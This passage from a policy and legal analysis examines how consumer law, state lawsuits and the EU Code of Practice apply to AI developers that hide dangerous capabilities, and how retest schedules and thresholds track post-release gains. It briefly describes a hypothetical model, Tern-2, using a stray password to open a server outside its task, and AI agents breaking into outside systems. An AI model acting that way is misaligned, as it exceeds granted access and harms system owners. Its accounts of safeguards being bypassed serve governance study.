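The developer might answer that a safety report is research, not advertising. Nike made a similar argument about press releases and letters in which it had responded to criticism of its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that Nike's factual statements about its own operations could count as commercial speech, because it had made them to a commercial audience and they were likely to influence sales. The parties settled before trial, so the ruling shows that such a claim can proceed, at least in California, but not that it would win.

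A better defence may be that buyers don't care. Someone who wants help with emails may not mind that the assistant can also write a working cyberattack, and a security team might pay more for that ability. The FTC's presumption about safety claims makes this argument harder to win but doesn't rule it out. Regulators would have a stronger case if the hidden capability threatened the customer directly. For example, a company might sell its model to businesses as a secure assistant while knowing that the model had used a stray password to open a server outside its task, as Tern-2 did.

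### Silence with no claim

If Tern-2's developer instead published no safety report, did not submit the model for review and advertised it only as fast and cheap, hiding the hacking result would probably be a pure omission. The FTC could argue that selling the model implies it is reasonably safe, but a model that can hack on request is still fit for ordinary uses such as writing emails. The FTC's argument would be stronger if the model were likely to attack a customer's own systems unprompted.

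The FTC would otherwise have to prove unfairness, and weighing harms against benefits would be harder than it was for tractors. Nobody could have used Harvester's warning to hurt a farmer, but if the developer announced that Tern-2 can break into a third of the tested programs, criminals might learn which model to buy before anyone had repaired the flaws. The developer could therefore claim that its silence protected people.

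That would justify keeping some details from the public, but it is a poor excuse for telling nobody, since the developer could have told government officials or the makers of the vulnerable software in confidence. Telling only an industry forum might not be enough. The FTC gave Harvester little credit for the 1958 memo because nothing showed that the warning had reached the people who drove the tractors.

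The commissioners normally expected markets to bring out useful information, since sellers gain from telling buyers what they want to know. They made an exception, and considered FTC action appropriate, when the fear of lawsuits and lost sales gives companies strong reasons to keep quiet. Kolt and colleagues described similar pressures on AI developers, so hidden capabilities seem to fit the exception well.

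### A broken voluntary promise

The FTC listed "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it had found deceptive. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing it to become public. Facebook had made the promise voluntarily, but that did not protect it from the charge.

Whether an AI company has broken a promise depends heavily on how the promise was worded. A company that pledged in 2023 to "work toward" sharing information could share very little and still claim to have kept its word. The pledge to publish a report on each significant new model is much easier for an outsider to check. Claims about the Accord's auditors are similarly specific. A company that told customers it had an independent external auditor when it had none would be making a false statement of fact.

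The promise must also have reached consumers in some form, because a private assurance to officials can't mislead buyers who never hear about it. This requirement matters less than it might seem to, since most of these pledges were public and companies often use them to reassure customers. A company that changes its mind can reduce its legal risk by announcing the change and taking down the old promise, so the public at least learns that the promise no longer holds.

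Voluntary standards can also matter in negligence lawsuits, where courts ask whether a company took reasonable care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that a framework such as the US standards agency's for AI risk can carry legal weight without any new regulation. Following industry practice is not always enough to show reasonable care. In a 1932 case they cite, a court ruled against a tugboat company whose boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none.

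### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steered answers

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies these principles to AI "steering", which means deliberately configuring a model to pursue some aim other than the accurate answer a user expects. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that companies that do this for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Trump had ordered a statement on the subject in December 2025, and the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on the draft.

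According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies' marketing has for years implied that their products give the best answer they can. Quietly steering a model away from that answer makes the implied claim false, but ordinary mistakes don't count as deception. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the FTC would treat misleading even a "significant minority" of consumers as deception.

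A company can avoid the charge by disclosing its model's aims, according to the summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the further the model departed from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure would have to be.

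The proposal is about what models tell people, but the same argument could apply to hidden capabilities. If years of marketing can amount to a promise of accuracy, years of describing a product as safe could amount to a promise that the company knows of no severe hazard. Many cases that look like pure omissions would then become half-truths, which are much easier to prosecute. The FTC has not said it would go this far.

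The proposal should not discourage safeguards. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reads it as leaving companies free to block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks. The firm also warns that a company could still be deceiving people if it claims its system makes fewer mistakes than it does.

Critics object to the government judging accuracy. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the FTC's AI proposal to the agency's failed attempt in 1978 to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes, after which Congress cut back its powers. These objections are weaker when a company's claims concern dangerous capabilities,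 because a court can compare those claims with the company's own test records without deciding which political opinions are true.

The FTC would also have trouble proving its case. Models already give different answers to the same question, and the agency has no test to tell a deliberate choice from an honest error, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*. The FTC had set no date for a final version of its statement after comments closed on 31 July. A final statement would only explain how the FTC reads existing law, and would not bind companies as a rule does.

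### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC also confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The investigation began in the summer, after a series of incidents in which AI agents entered or interfered with outside computer systems.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*). The FTC also plans to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas concern possible consumer-protection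 violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

The request for both marketing material and incident records suggests a deception case, since lawyers could compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. The FTC has not said it has found any violation.

At an event in September, FTC chairman Ferguson said the agency's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He also said developers should answer for harm their agents cause. A breach usually has identifiable victims and a date, so the data-breach power would suit an agent that broke into a database much better than a capability that nobody has used yet.

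It is uncertain how far the FTC will go. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the lawyer DiResta recounts that the administration told the agency in its 2025 AI plan to review investigations and past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. DiResta writes that the FTC has since set aside an order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, but still pursues deceptive claims about AI products. Frankfurt Kurnit expects commissioners whom the president can remove at will to follow the president's priorities more closely, so enforcement could change quickly in either direction.

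### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC by filing suits. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, naming both OpenAI and Altman. The state accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Its complaint quotes OpenAI's assurances, such as a description of safety as "core to our mission" and LinkedIn advertisements promising "always-on teen safety protections" (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*).

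Other states have acted in separate groups. In June, New York and California led a multistate investigation into whether OpenAI has been open about its products' risks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). That demand was not a lawsuit.

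Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Each state filed in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026), so OpenAI faces eight cases that could end differently. California sued in mid-November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

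The October suits are mostly about what ChatGPT says to users. They allege that it reinforces delusions, encourages dangerous behaviour and helps people plan violence, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026, carrying Reuters' account).

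This last request deals directly with a dangerous capability, but it is unusual in a consumer case. A judge can compare an advertisement with a company's records, but few courts have the expertise to decide whether an unreleased model is aligned, and researchers disagree about how to test for alignment. The claims about misleading safety statements have much firmer support in existing law.

### State and European rules on concealment

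Many state consumer laws explicitly prohibit concealment. Arizona's bans the "concealment, suppression or omission of any material fact" if the seller intends others to rely on the concealment, and Iowa, Arkansas, Kansas and West Virginia have similar provisions. So in those five states, OpenAI can't use the FTC's distinction between half-truths and pure omissions as a complete defence. The states still have to prove that the fact was material and, in most of the five, that OpenAI intended people to rely on the omission. Proving that intent usually requires internal documents.

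California's SB 53, a law written for frontier AI, also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not misstate how far they follow their own published safety frameworks, and the state can penalise them for breaking those frameworks. The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so a false claim about a lesser hacking danger would have to be challenged under ordinary consumer law.

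| Law | Does silence count? | Penalty for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Only if it makes a claim misleading or is unfair | No fine; an order and sometimes refunds |
| Arizona and Iowa consumer laws | Yes, if the seller meant others to rely on it | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation in Arizona, $40,000 per violation in Iowa |
| California SB 53, false-statement rule | Only if it makes a statement misleading | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
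| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes, if the average consumer needs the information to choose | Varies by country; for some cross-border cases the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover |

Under the European directive, a company also misleads consumers if it says it is bound by a code of conduct but breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code, and this is likely to change what the average consumer buys. The directive separately bans falsely claiming to have signed a code or to have approval from a public or private body.

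If a developer advertises that it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, it could fall under this rule by then withholding an evaluation that the Code requires. An aspiration to cooperate with researchers would not be a firm enough commitment. Officials would also have to show that the breach mattered to ordinary consumers. The directive does not protect businesses as customers, although they buy a great deal of AI.

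European fines have often been small. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over the same diesel cars, the most it could then impose. Later reforms raised the maximum fine for coordinated cases across several countries.

### Weak penalties for a first offence

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, as Take-Two's case showed. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled out the method the agency had used for decades to win refunds in federal court. The FTC can still get money back for consumers, but the process is slower. It must first win its own administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency would have a fairly good chance of meeting that standard against a developer that knowingly removed a bad result from its public report, but probably not against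 one that had tested carelessly.

Later offences can be far more expensive. Facebook paid no fine when it settled the FTC's privacy charges, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking the resulting order. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had already ruled the same practice unlawful in a contested case. Settlements don't count, so the FTC couldn't use the Take-Two or TRUSTe cases to seek these penalties from an AI developer.

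States can impose substantial penalties for a first offense. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for marketing pelvic implants without adequately describing risks it knew about. The penalty was $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The case is probably the closest American precedent for heavily penalizing a company that didn't disclose a known hazard, although patients had the implants inside their bodies, and chatbot users are much less exposed to a chatbot's hacking ability.

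### Harm to people who aren't customers

Consumer law mainly protects buyers, and most of the people a dangerous capability could hurt have never bought the model. In the Volkswagen settlements, car owners got refunds because advertisements had misled them. People who breathed the exhaust had bought nothing, and the government used environmental law to make the company pay about $2.9 billion into a fund to reduce pollution. No equivalent federal law covers the release of a dangerous AI capability.

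Unfairness can apply more broadly than deception. The tractor decision protected anyone who operated a Harvester machine, including people who had not bought it. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC action against Accusearch, a website that sold private telephone records. The people it had injured were those whose records it sold, not its customers. In 2015 another appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel company Wyndham over weak security, rejecting the argument that only the hackers were to blame.

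A hospital that criminals attacked with Tern-2 could cite the Wyndham and Accusearch rulings. But Wyndham held its own guests' data and Accusearch itself sold the victims' records, while Tern-2's developer would only have supplied a tool. The states' public-nuisance claims against OpenAI avoid this problem because they allege harm to residents in general. How judges will treat a nuisance claim over software is uncertain.

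### Candid reports as evidence

Developers fear, with some reason, that an honest report will be used against them in a lawsuit. Harvester's own engineering tests helped prove that it had known about the hazard. The FTC's investigation followed incidents that the AI companies had disclosed themselves, and the agency is asking for more of their records. The commissioners in the tractor case also acknowledged that a seller who has to disclose one fact may volunteer fewer others.

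Hiding a hazard also creates legal risk. A company that tells customers about the hazard removes the main element of a deception claim. The FTC commissioners issued no order against Harvester, partly because it had decided on its 1980 warning programme before it learned of the agency's interest. Earlier full disclosure would have served Harvester even better, since accidents continued during the 17 years when it gave customers only partial warnings.

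Kierans and colleagues make a similar argument from the nuclear industry. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of risk management can significantly reduce liability and improve access to insurance, and they expect the same for careful AI developers. The argument is weaker for a company whose records show that it saw a danger and launched anyway, because those records would help the people suing it.

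A safe harbour like the one Kolt and colleagues propose could protect what developers tell a reviewer in confidence without protecting what they tell buyers. Tern-2's developer could admit its 31% hacking score to a reviewer and plaintiffs couldn't use that admission against it, but it would still be liable for advertising the 4.5%. Legislators would also have to keep the underlying test records open to investigators, even when the report itself is protected, so that companies couldn't hide evidence by giving it to the reviewer.

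## What happens when a model's capabilities change after release?

A developer's report describes a model as it was when tested, but what people can do with the model may keep growing for months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". An honest report can therefore go out of date while customers and officials still rely on it, and often nobody has a clear duty to correct it.

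### How a released model becomes more dangerous

Changes that the developer makes itself, such as training the model further, connecting it to new tools, or letting it use more computing power on each answer, are the easiest to catch, because the developer plans them and can test them before customers get them. But they can come quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a reviewer who visited once a year would have examined only one of the three.

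Users can also add tools to a model or train it further, and this can be very cheap. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an AI hacking agent on a small budget, using methods such as repeated attempts, refined instructions and self-training. With the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end Nvidia chip, they raised the agent's success rate on a set of practice hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. A 40% relative gain would take an agent from 30% to 42%, for example. The puzzles are much easier than breaking into a real company, so the result is stronger evidence that agents can be improved cheaply than that the improved agent was dangerous.

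The person who improves a model after its release is the first to learn of the improvement. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may notice unusual requests in its logs, but it cannot see what users do with copies they have downloaded.

Better elicitation can reveal an ability that the model had all along. An evaluator, an academic or a criminal might find it first, and the developer's tests may have missed it for mundane reasons. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low.

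When a safeguard fails, the model's underlying abilities stay the same but more people can use them. The first person to know is whoever got past the filter, who may be a researcher who reports the bypass, as happened before the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, or an attacker who does not report it. The developer can usually repair a filter on its own servers without changing the model.

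Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up its files, it can't recall them. Anyone can copy the weights, train away the model's refusals and keep the result. The developer can, however, test before release how dangerous an altered copy might become. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger threshold, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. Researchers can repeat the exercise with later methods, but OpenAI can't reverse the release if the results change.

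| What changes | Who learns first | Who could report it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The developer | The developer, before release | Delay the update or add safeguards |
| Users add tools or training | The user | The user; the developer, if its logs show it | Block the use on its own servers |
| Better elicitation reveals an ability | Whoever finds the method | Evaluators, researchers, the developer | Add safeguards or restrict access |
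| A safeguard fails | Whoever gets past it | Researchers, bug hunters, the developer | Repair the filter or withdraw the model |
| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone who tests a copy | Anyone who tests a copy | Warn people; it cannot recall copies |

Under the California and New York laws, a developer's update to a model can trigger a new public report, but a user's low-cost improvement or a better test method would not. If harm followed, the incident rules might apply.

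### How game rating boards handle updates

Game ratings face a similar problem because publishers often change games after release. Publishers must disclose locked content to the rating board, so the board should already know about anything players later unlock. Under the ESRB's rules, a game's rating normally covers its add-ons. If an add-on contains stronger material than the game's rating allows, the publisher must submit it, and the board may give it a rating of its own.

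The ESRB says that if it finds a required update doesn't fit a game's original rating, it changes the rating of the game itself and notifies the developer and online shops. AI reviewers could also treat optional and required updates differently. An optional tool that lets a model scan networks for weaknesses could have its own assessment, while an update that reaches every customer would change the model's main grade.

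The ESRB does not rate online play but warns buyers about it, with notices such as "Users Interact", which means that they may encounter unfiltered material from other players. Its *Rating Categories* states that these notices do not affect a game's age category. The board has warned of user-generated content since 1997. In 2008, when a game built around players' own levels was about to be released, the board said publishers had a "key part to play" in regulating such content, as Alexander reported in *ESRB* (2008). A similar notice for AI would be accurate but nearly useless, because users can extend almost every model. Reviewers need to know how much a model's abilities increase when users extend it.

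The International Age Rating Coalition, a group of national and regional rating boards, runs the automatic questionnaire for games and apps sold only online. When Microsoft (2016) adopted the system for its app store, it told developers they could update the questionnaire and get a new rating if they changed an app's content. Microsoft also lets developers declare that an add-on needs no stricter rating than the game it extends. In both cases, the developer is the first to judge whether a change matters.

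According to PEGI, the European game rating system, rating boards examine a cross-section of ratings after release, using keyword searches, checks on the most downloaded products and requests from consumers. Corrections then go straight to online shops' systems. PEGI considers checks before release impractical because these shops receive thousands of new products a day and even more updates.

A model that runs on its developer's servers resembles a downloadable game, since one company can change both the product and the label. An open-weight model is more like a boxed game that customers have already taken home. Rating bodies check online games late mainly because there are so many of them, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so reviewers could examine every significant update before release. Early review also matters more for AI. A wrong age label can do some harm in the days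 before someone corrects it, but a criminal might need only one day with a model that can break into a hospital's computer systems.

### When developers have to test again

The European Commission's Code of Practice has Europe's most detailed rules on changes to a model. Developers that sign its safety chapter must choose "trigger points" for extra tests throughout a model's life. These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses to answer, or the tools and other resources it can use. The tests can be light and automated. If they reveal a problem, the developer must investigate further, and may have to repeat the whole risk assessment.

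A signatory must also update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Examples include further training, new tools, greater computing power, near misses and better ways of testing. So the Code, unlike the state laws, covers improvements that the developer didn't make. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish a full assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market.

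For other changes, the developer has only "a reasonable amount of time". The Code is much stricter once harm has occurred. A developer normally has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. A developer that learns its model could cause a breach has no fixed deadline, although that report would be more useful to defenders because they could still act on it.

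As a backstop, the Code requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as an accepted reference model. The exception for unchanged capabilities is the weakest, because a developer can only know that capabilities haven't changed by testing the model again with current methods.

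Signatories must also look for information from outside sources. The Code suggests rewards for people who find flaws, anonymous reporting channels, and monitoring of software repositories, known malware and public forums. This monitoring is one of the few ways to learn what people do with downloaded copies. In most cases, signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. These rules give a researcher who discovers a new elicitation method a safe way to report it. However, the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and an "adequate number" of evaluators could be very small.

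OpenAI's public rules are looser than the Code in places. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its reports every six months, and exempts models whose capabilities have not materially changed. It "may from time to time" run lighter tests, while the Code calls for them throughout a model's life. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, so the full version may be stricter, but a reader with only the summary could not hold the company to a testing schedule.

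Anthropic has a firmer timetable. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, including older ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. But neither of these interim requirements covers a released model that becomes more dangerous because someone finds a better way to use it.

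If Anthropic discovers a new capability in a released model, it could wait until the next Risk Report to disclose it. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so Anthropic could leave out anything it learned after that date until the following report, up to six months later. The longest delay the policy allows is therefore about seven months. Anthropic could publish sooner, and it releases system cards with its new models, but a reviewer can't count on either to cover an older model.

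In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body and says developers would "work with the Standards Body to address any critical post-release vulnerabilities". He doesn't specify who must report a vulnerability, how soon, or what makes one critical. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and could then retest models already on sale, but Hassabis doesn't say whether a model that had passed the old tests would have to take the new ones.

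Brundage and colleagues suggest that how often auditors review something should depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically, review its models after major releases and serious incidents, and use automated checks to monitor public interfaces continuously. Findings would lapse automatically once the conditions the auditors had listed no longer held. The Code has a weaker version of this rule, in which the developer both lists the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its safety case and judges whether they have occurred.

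### A worked example: when should the next test be?

Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of the tasks in a hacking test at release, and its developer's danger threshold is 50%. People then find better tools and methods, which multiply the model's odds of success by 1.5 every three months. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 at release and 1 at the threshold. The example uses odds because repeatedly multiplying the score itself would eventually push it past 100%.

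The odds have to grow fourfold. That takes ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 3.4 quarters, or a little over ten months.

| Months after release | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Score | 20% | 27% | 36% | 46% | 56% |

An annual review at month 12 would find a score of 56%, nearly two months after the model crossed the threshold. Quarterly tests alone would detect the crossing no sooner, because the model would still pass at month 9 with 46% and the next test would be at month 12. The developer would gain from quarterly testing only if it acted on the trend. By month 6 it would have three results showing the odds growing by half each quarter, and could predict the crossing about four months ahead.

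A safety margin achieves the same thing without a forecast. The developer acts when the score reaches a lower trigger, set so that the model can't cross the real threshold before the next test. If the odds of success grow by a factor of 1.5 each quarter and the real threshold is a score of 50%, the highest trigger score that works with *n* quarters between tests is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5^*n*).

| Time between tests | If the developer acts at 50% | Trigger with a margin | If the developer acts at the trigger |
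|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Nearly 2 months late | 16% | At release |
| 6 months | Nearly 2 months late | 31% | Month 6, about 4 months early |
| 3 months | Nearly 2 months late | 40% | Month 9, over a month early |
| 1 month | About 3 weeks late | 47% | Month 10, about a week early |

The margin and the testing interval have to be set together. With a 40% trigger and annual tests, the developer would still not act until month 12. Testing only once a year would require a trigger of 16%, which this model already exceeds on the day of release. The developer would have to add safeguards before launch or agree to test more often.

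Developers also need time to build new safeguards. If that takes two months, a developer that tests quarterly has to allow for five months of growth, which lowers the trigger to about 34%. The model would reach that level at the month 6 test.

The example is simpler than real testing, partly because scores are uncertain. If the test has 100 independent tasks, a score of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the developer couldn't rule out at month 9 that the model had already crossed the threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that the model had, even without direct evidence. A developer following that practice would act at month 9.

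The growth rate is also a guess. If the odds doubled every quarter instead, the model would reach 50% at month 6, and a quarterly tester with a 40% trigger would not see the trigger crossed until that day. A powerful new tool could cause a larger jump overnight. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. The Code also calls for a margin that allows for later improvements, weak elicitation and failing safeguards, but leaves its size to the developer.

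The example also assumes that each test uses the latest tools and methods. If the developer reruns its original test on an unchanged model, it will get about 20% every time, however dangerous the model has become in other people's hands. A proper retest takes skilled work, so very short intervals can be a mistake. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then lengthened its interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. A longer interval is defensible if the margin grows to match. In the example, careful tests every six months with a 31% trigger would give defenders more warning than quarterly tests with no margin.

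### Thresholds that change after release

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by raising the threshold. In the example, raising it from 50% to 70% would delay the crossing from month 10 to between months 16 and 17, although the model would be just as dangerous.

Companies have several times changed their risk thresholds and the actions those thresholds trigger. Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after a rewrite that month, the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI said it had streamlined its levels to two clear thresholds tied to specific commitments.

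In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophes unless adequate measures were in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

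Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research as it was becoming harder to judge whether models had crossed it. The 2025 policy set the threshold at fully automating entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later. The July 2026 version sets the threshold at replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress in a way that automation could plausibly explain. A model that could automate only entry-level research would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

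In May 2026 the company also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a few weeks before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said it did this to track the threat more closely.

There are good reasons to rewrite a threshold. People wrote the early ones before anyone knew how these abilities would develop, and a threshold that measures the wrong thing gives false reassurance. Anthropic publishes old versions of its thresholds and logs its changes, and its Risk Reports now cover all its public models, whether or not they cross a threshold. Around the time of the February statement, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 despite concluding that the model was below the threshold. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or changing it for its own benefit.

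According to CSET, the EU Code's thresholds keep developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release, because developers must define them in advance. Signatories can still change these thresholds by updating their frameworks, as long as they log what changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update.

The public may learn that a developer has changed its thresholds only after the change takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect, but OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework within 30 days of making them, so it could release a model under a threshold that outsiders haven't seen. Reviewers could largely solve this problem by reporting each model's results against both the threshold that applied at its release and the current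 one.

Companies also need a fixed point of comparison, because a threshold can weaken even if nobody rewrites it. If a developer measures how much a model helps beyond what people can already get, every new model on the market makes the next one look less dangerous. OpenAI avoids this for known biological and chemical threats by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic similarly gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its novel weapons threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 exception for "critical" models, however, a careless rival can loosen the limit for everyone else.

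### When open-weight models catch up

An ability that one company discloses and restricts usually appears later in open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated the delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking ability alone, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

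Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because a model can catch up on general benchmarks before it catches up on hacking. If the same delay applied to the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April, an open model would have matched them between early October and early November. This estimate is rough because a single gap can't predict when a particular skill will spread, and Mythos Preview was never on general sale.

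Still, a disclosure about a closed model also helps forecast what open models will be able to do. The people who defend hospitals and power grids have perhaps half a year before attackers can run something similar with no filters or logs. Reviewers could add to each disclosure the date by which they expect open models to have the same capability, and revise it as those models improve. Software makers would then know how urgently to fix the flaws a model has found.

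Some rules could stop covering a dangerous capability as the field advances. Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as "Frontier" if it met benchmark thresholds that rise over time, and other models would be exempt. An open-weight model could match the hacking ability of last spring's restricted model yet escape testing because the thresholds had risen. Brundage and colleagues' definition, which includes any model no more than a year behind the best, would cover it, given the current gap between open-weight models and the best ones. A fixed threshold for each danger would be safer than either approach, because a model that can break into a power company's network remains dangerous after a better one appears.

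The Code also lets a developer stop following the commitments on protecting a model from theft once at least one openly downloadable model has superior capabilities. This makes sense when the open model is better at everything, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing the closed one. But the closed model might be weaker overall and still stronger in biology, and the Code does not specify how to compare the two. A developer that relied on overall scores could drop its protections while the model's biology capabilities were still worth stealing.

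Open weights make one part of disclosure easier, because anyone with enough computing power can test the model without the developer's permission, a contract or a five-day deadline. An outside evaluator is therefore well placed to be the first to report that an open model has reached a restricted ability, even if the developer is in another country and answers to no American review body. But the report can only help people prepare, because nobody can withdraw the model.

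## Do developers disclose honestly when disclosure is voluntary?

A developer that reports a dangerous capability can expect to pay for it through delay, lost sales or unwelcome attention. If it keeps quiet, it pays only if someone finds out. Leaving conscience aside, concealment is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *F* < *C*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty that follows and *C* is the cost of disclosing.

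In an invented example, reporting a capability would delay a launch by a month and cost the developer $300 million, while hiding it would carry a 20% chance of detection. The penalty would have to exceed $300 million ÷ 0.2, or $1.5 billion, to make disclosure cheaper on average. With a 5% chance of detection, it would have to exceed $6 billion.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $300 million |
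|---|---|---|
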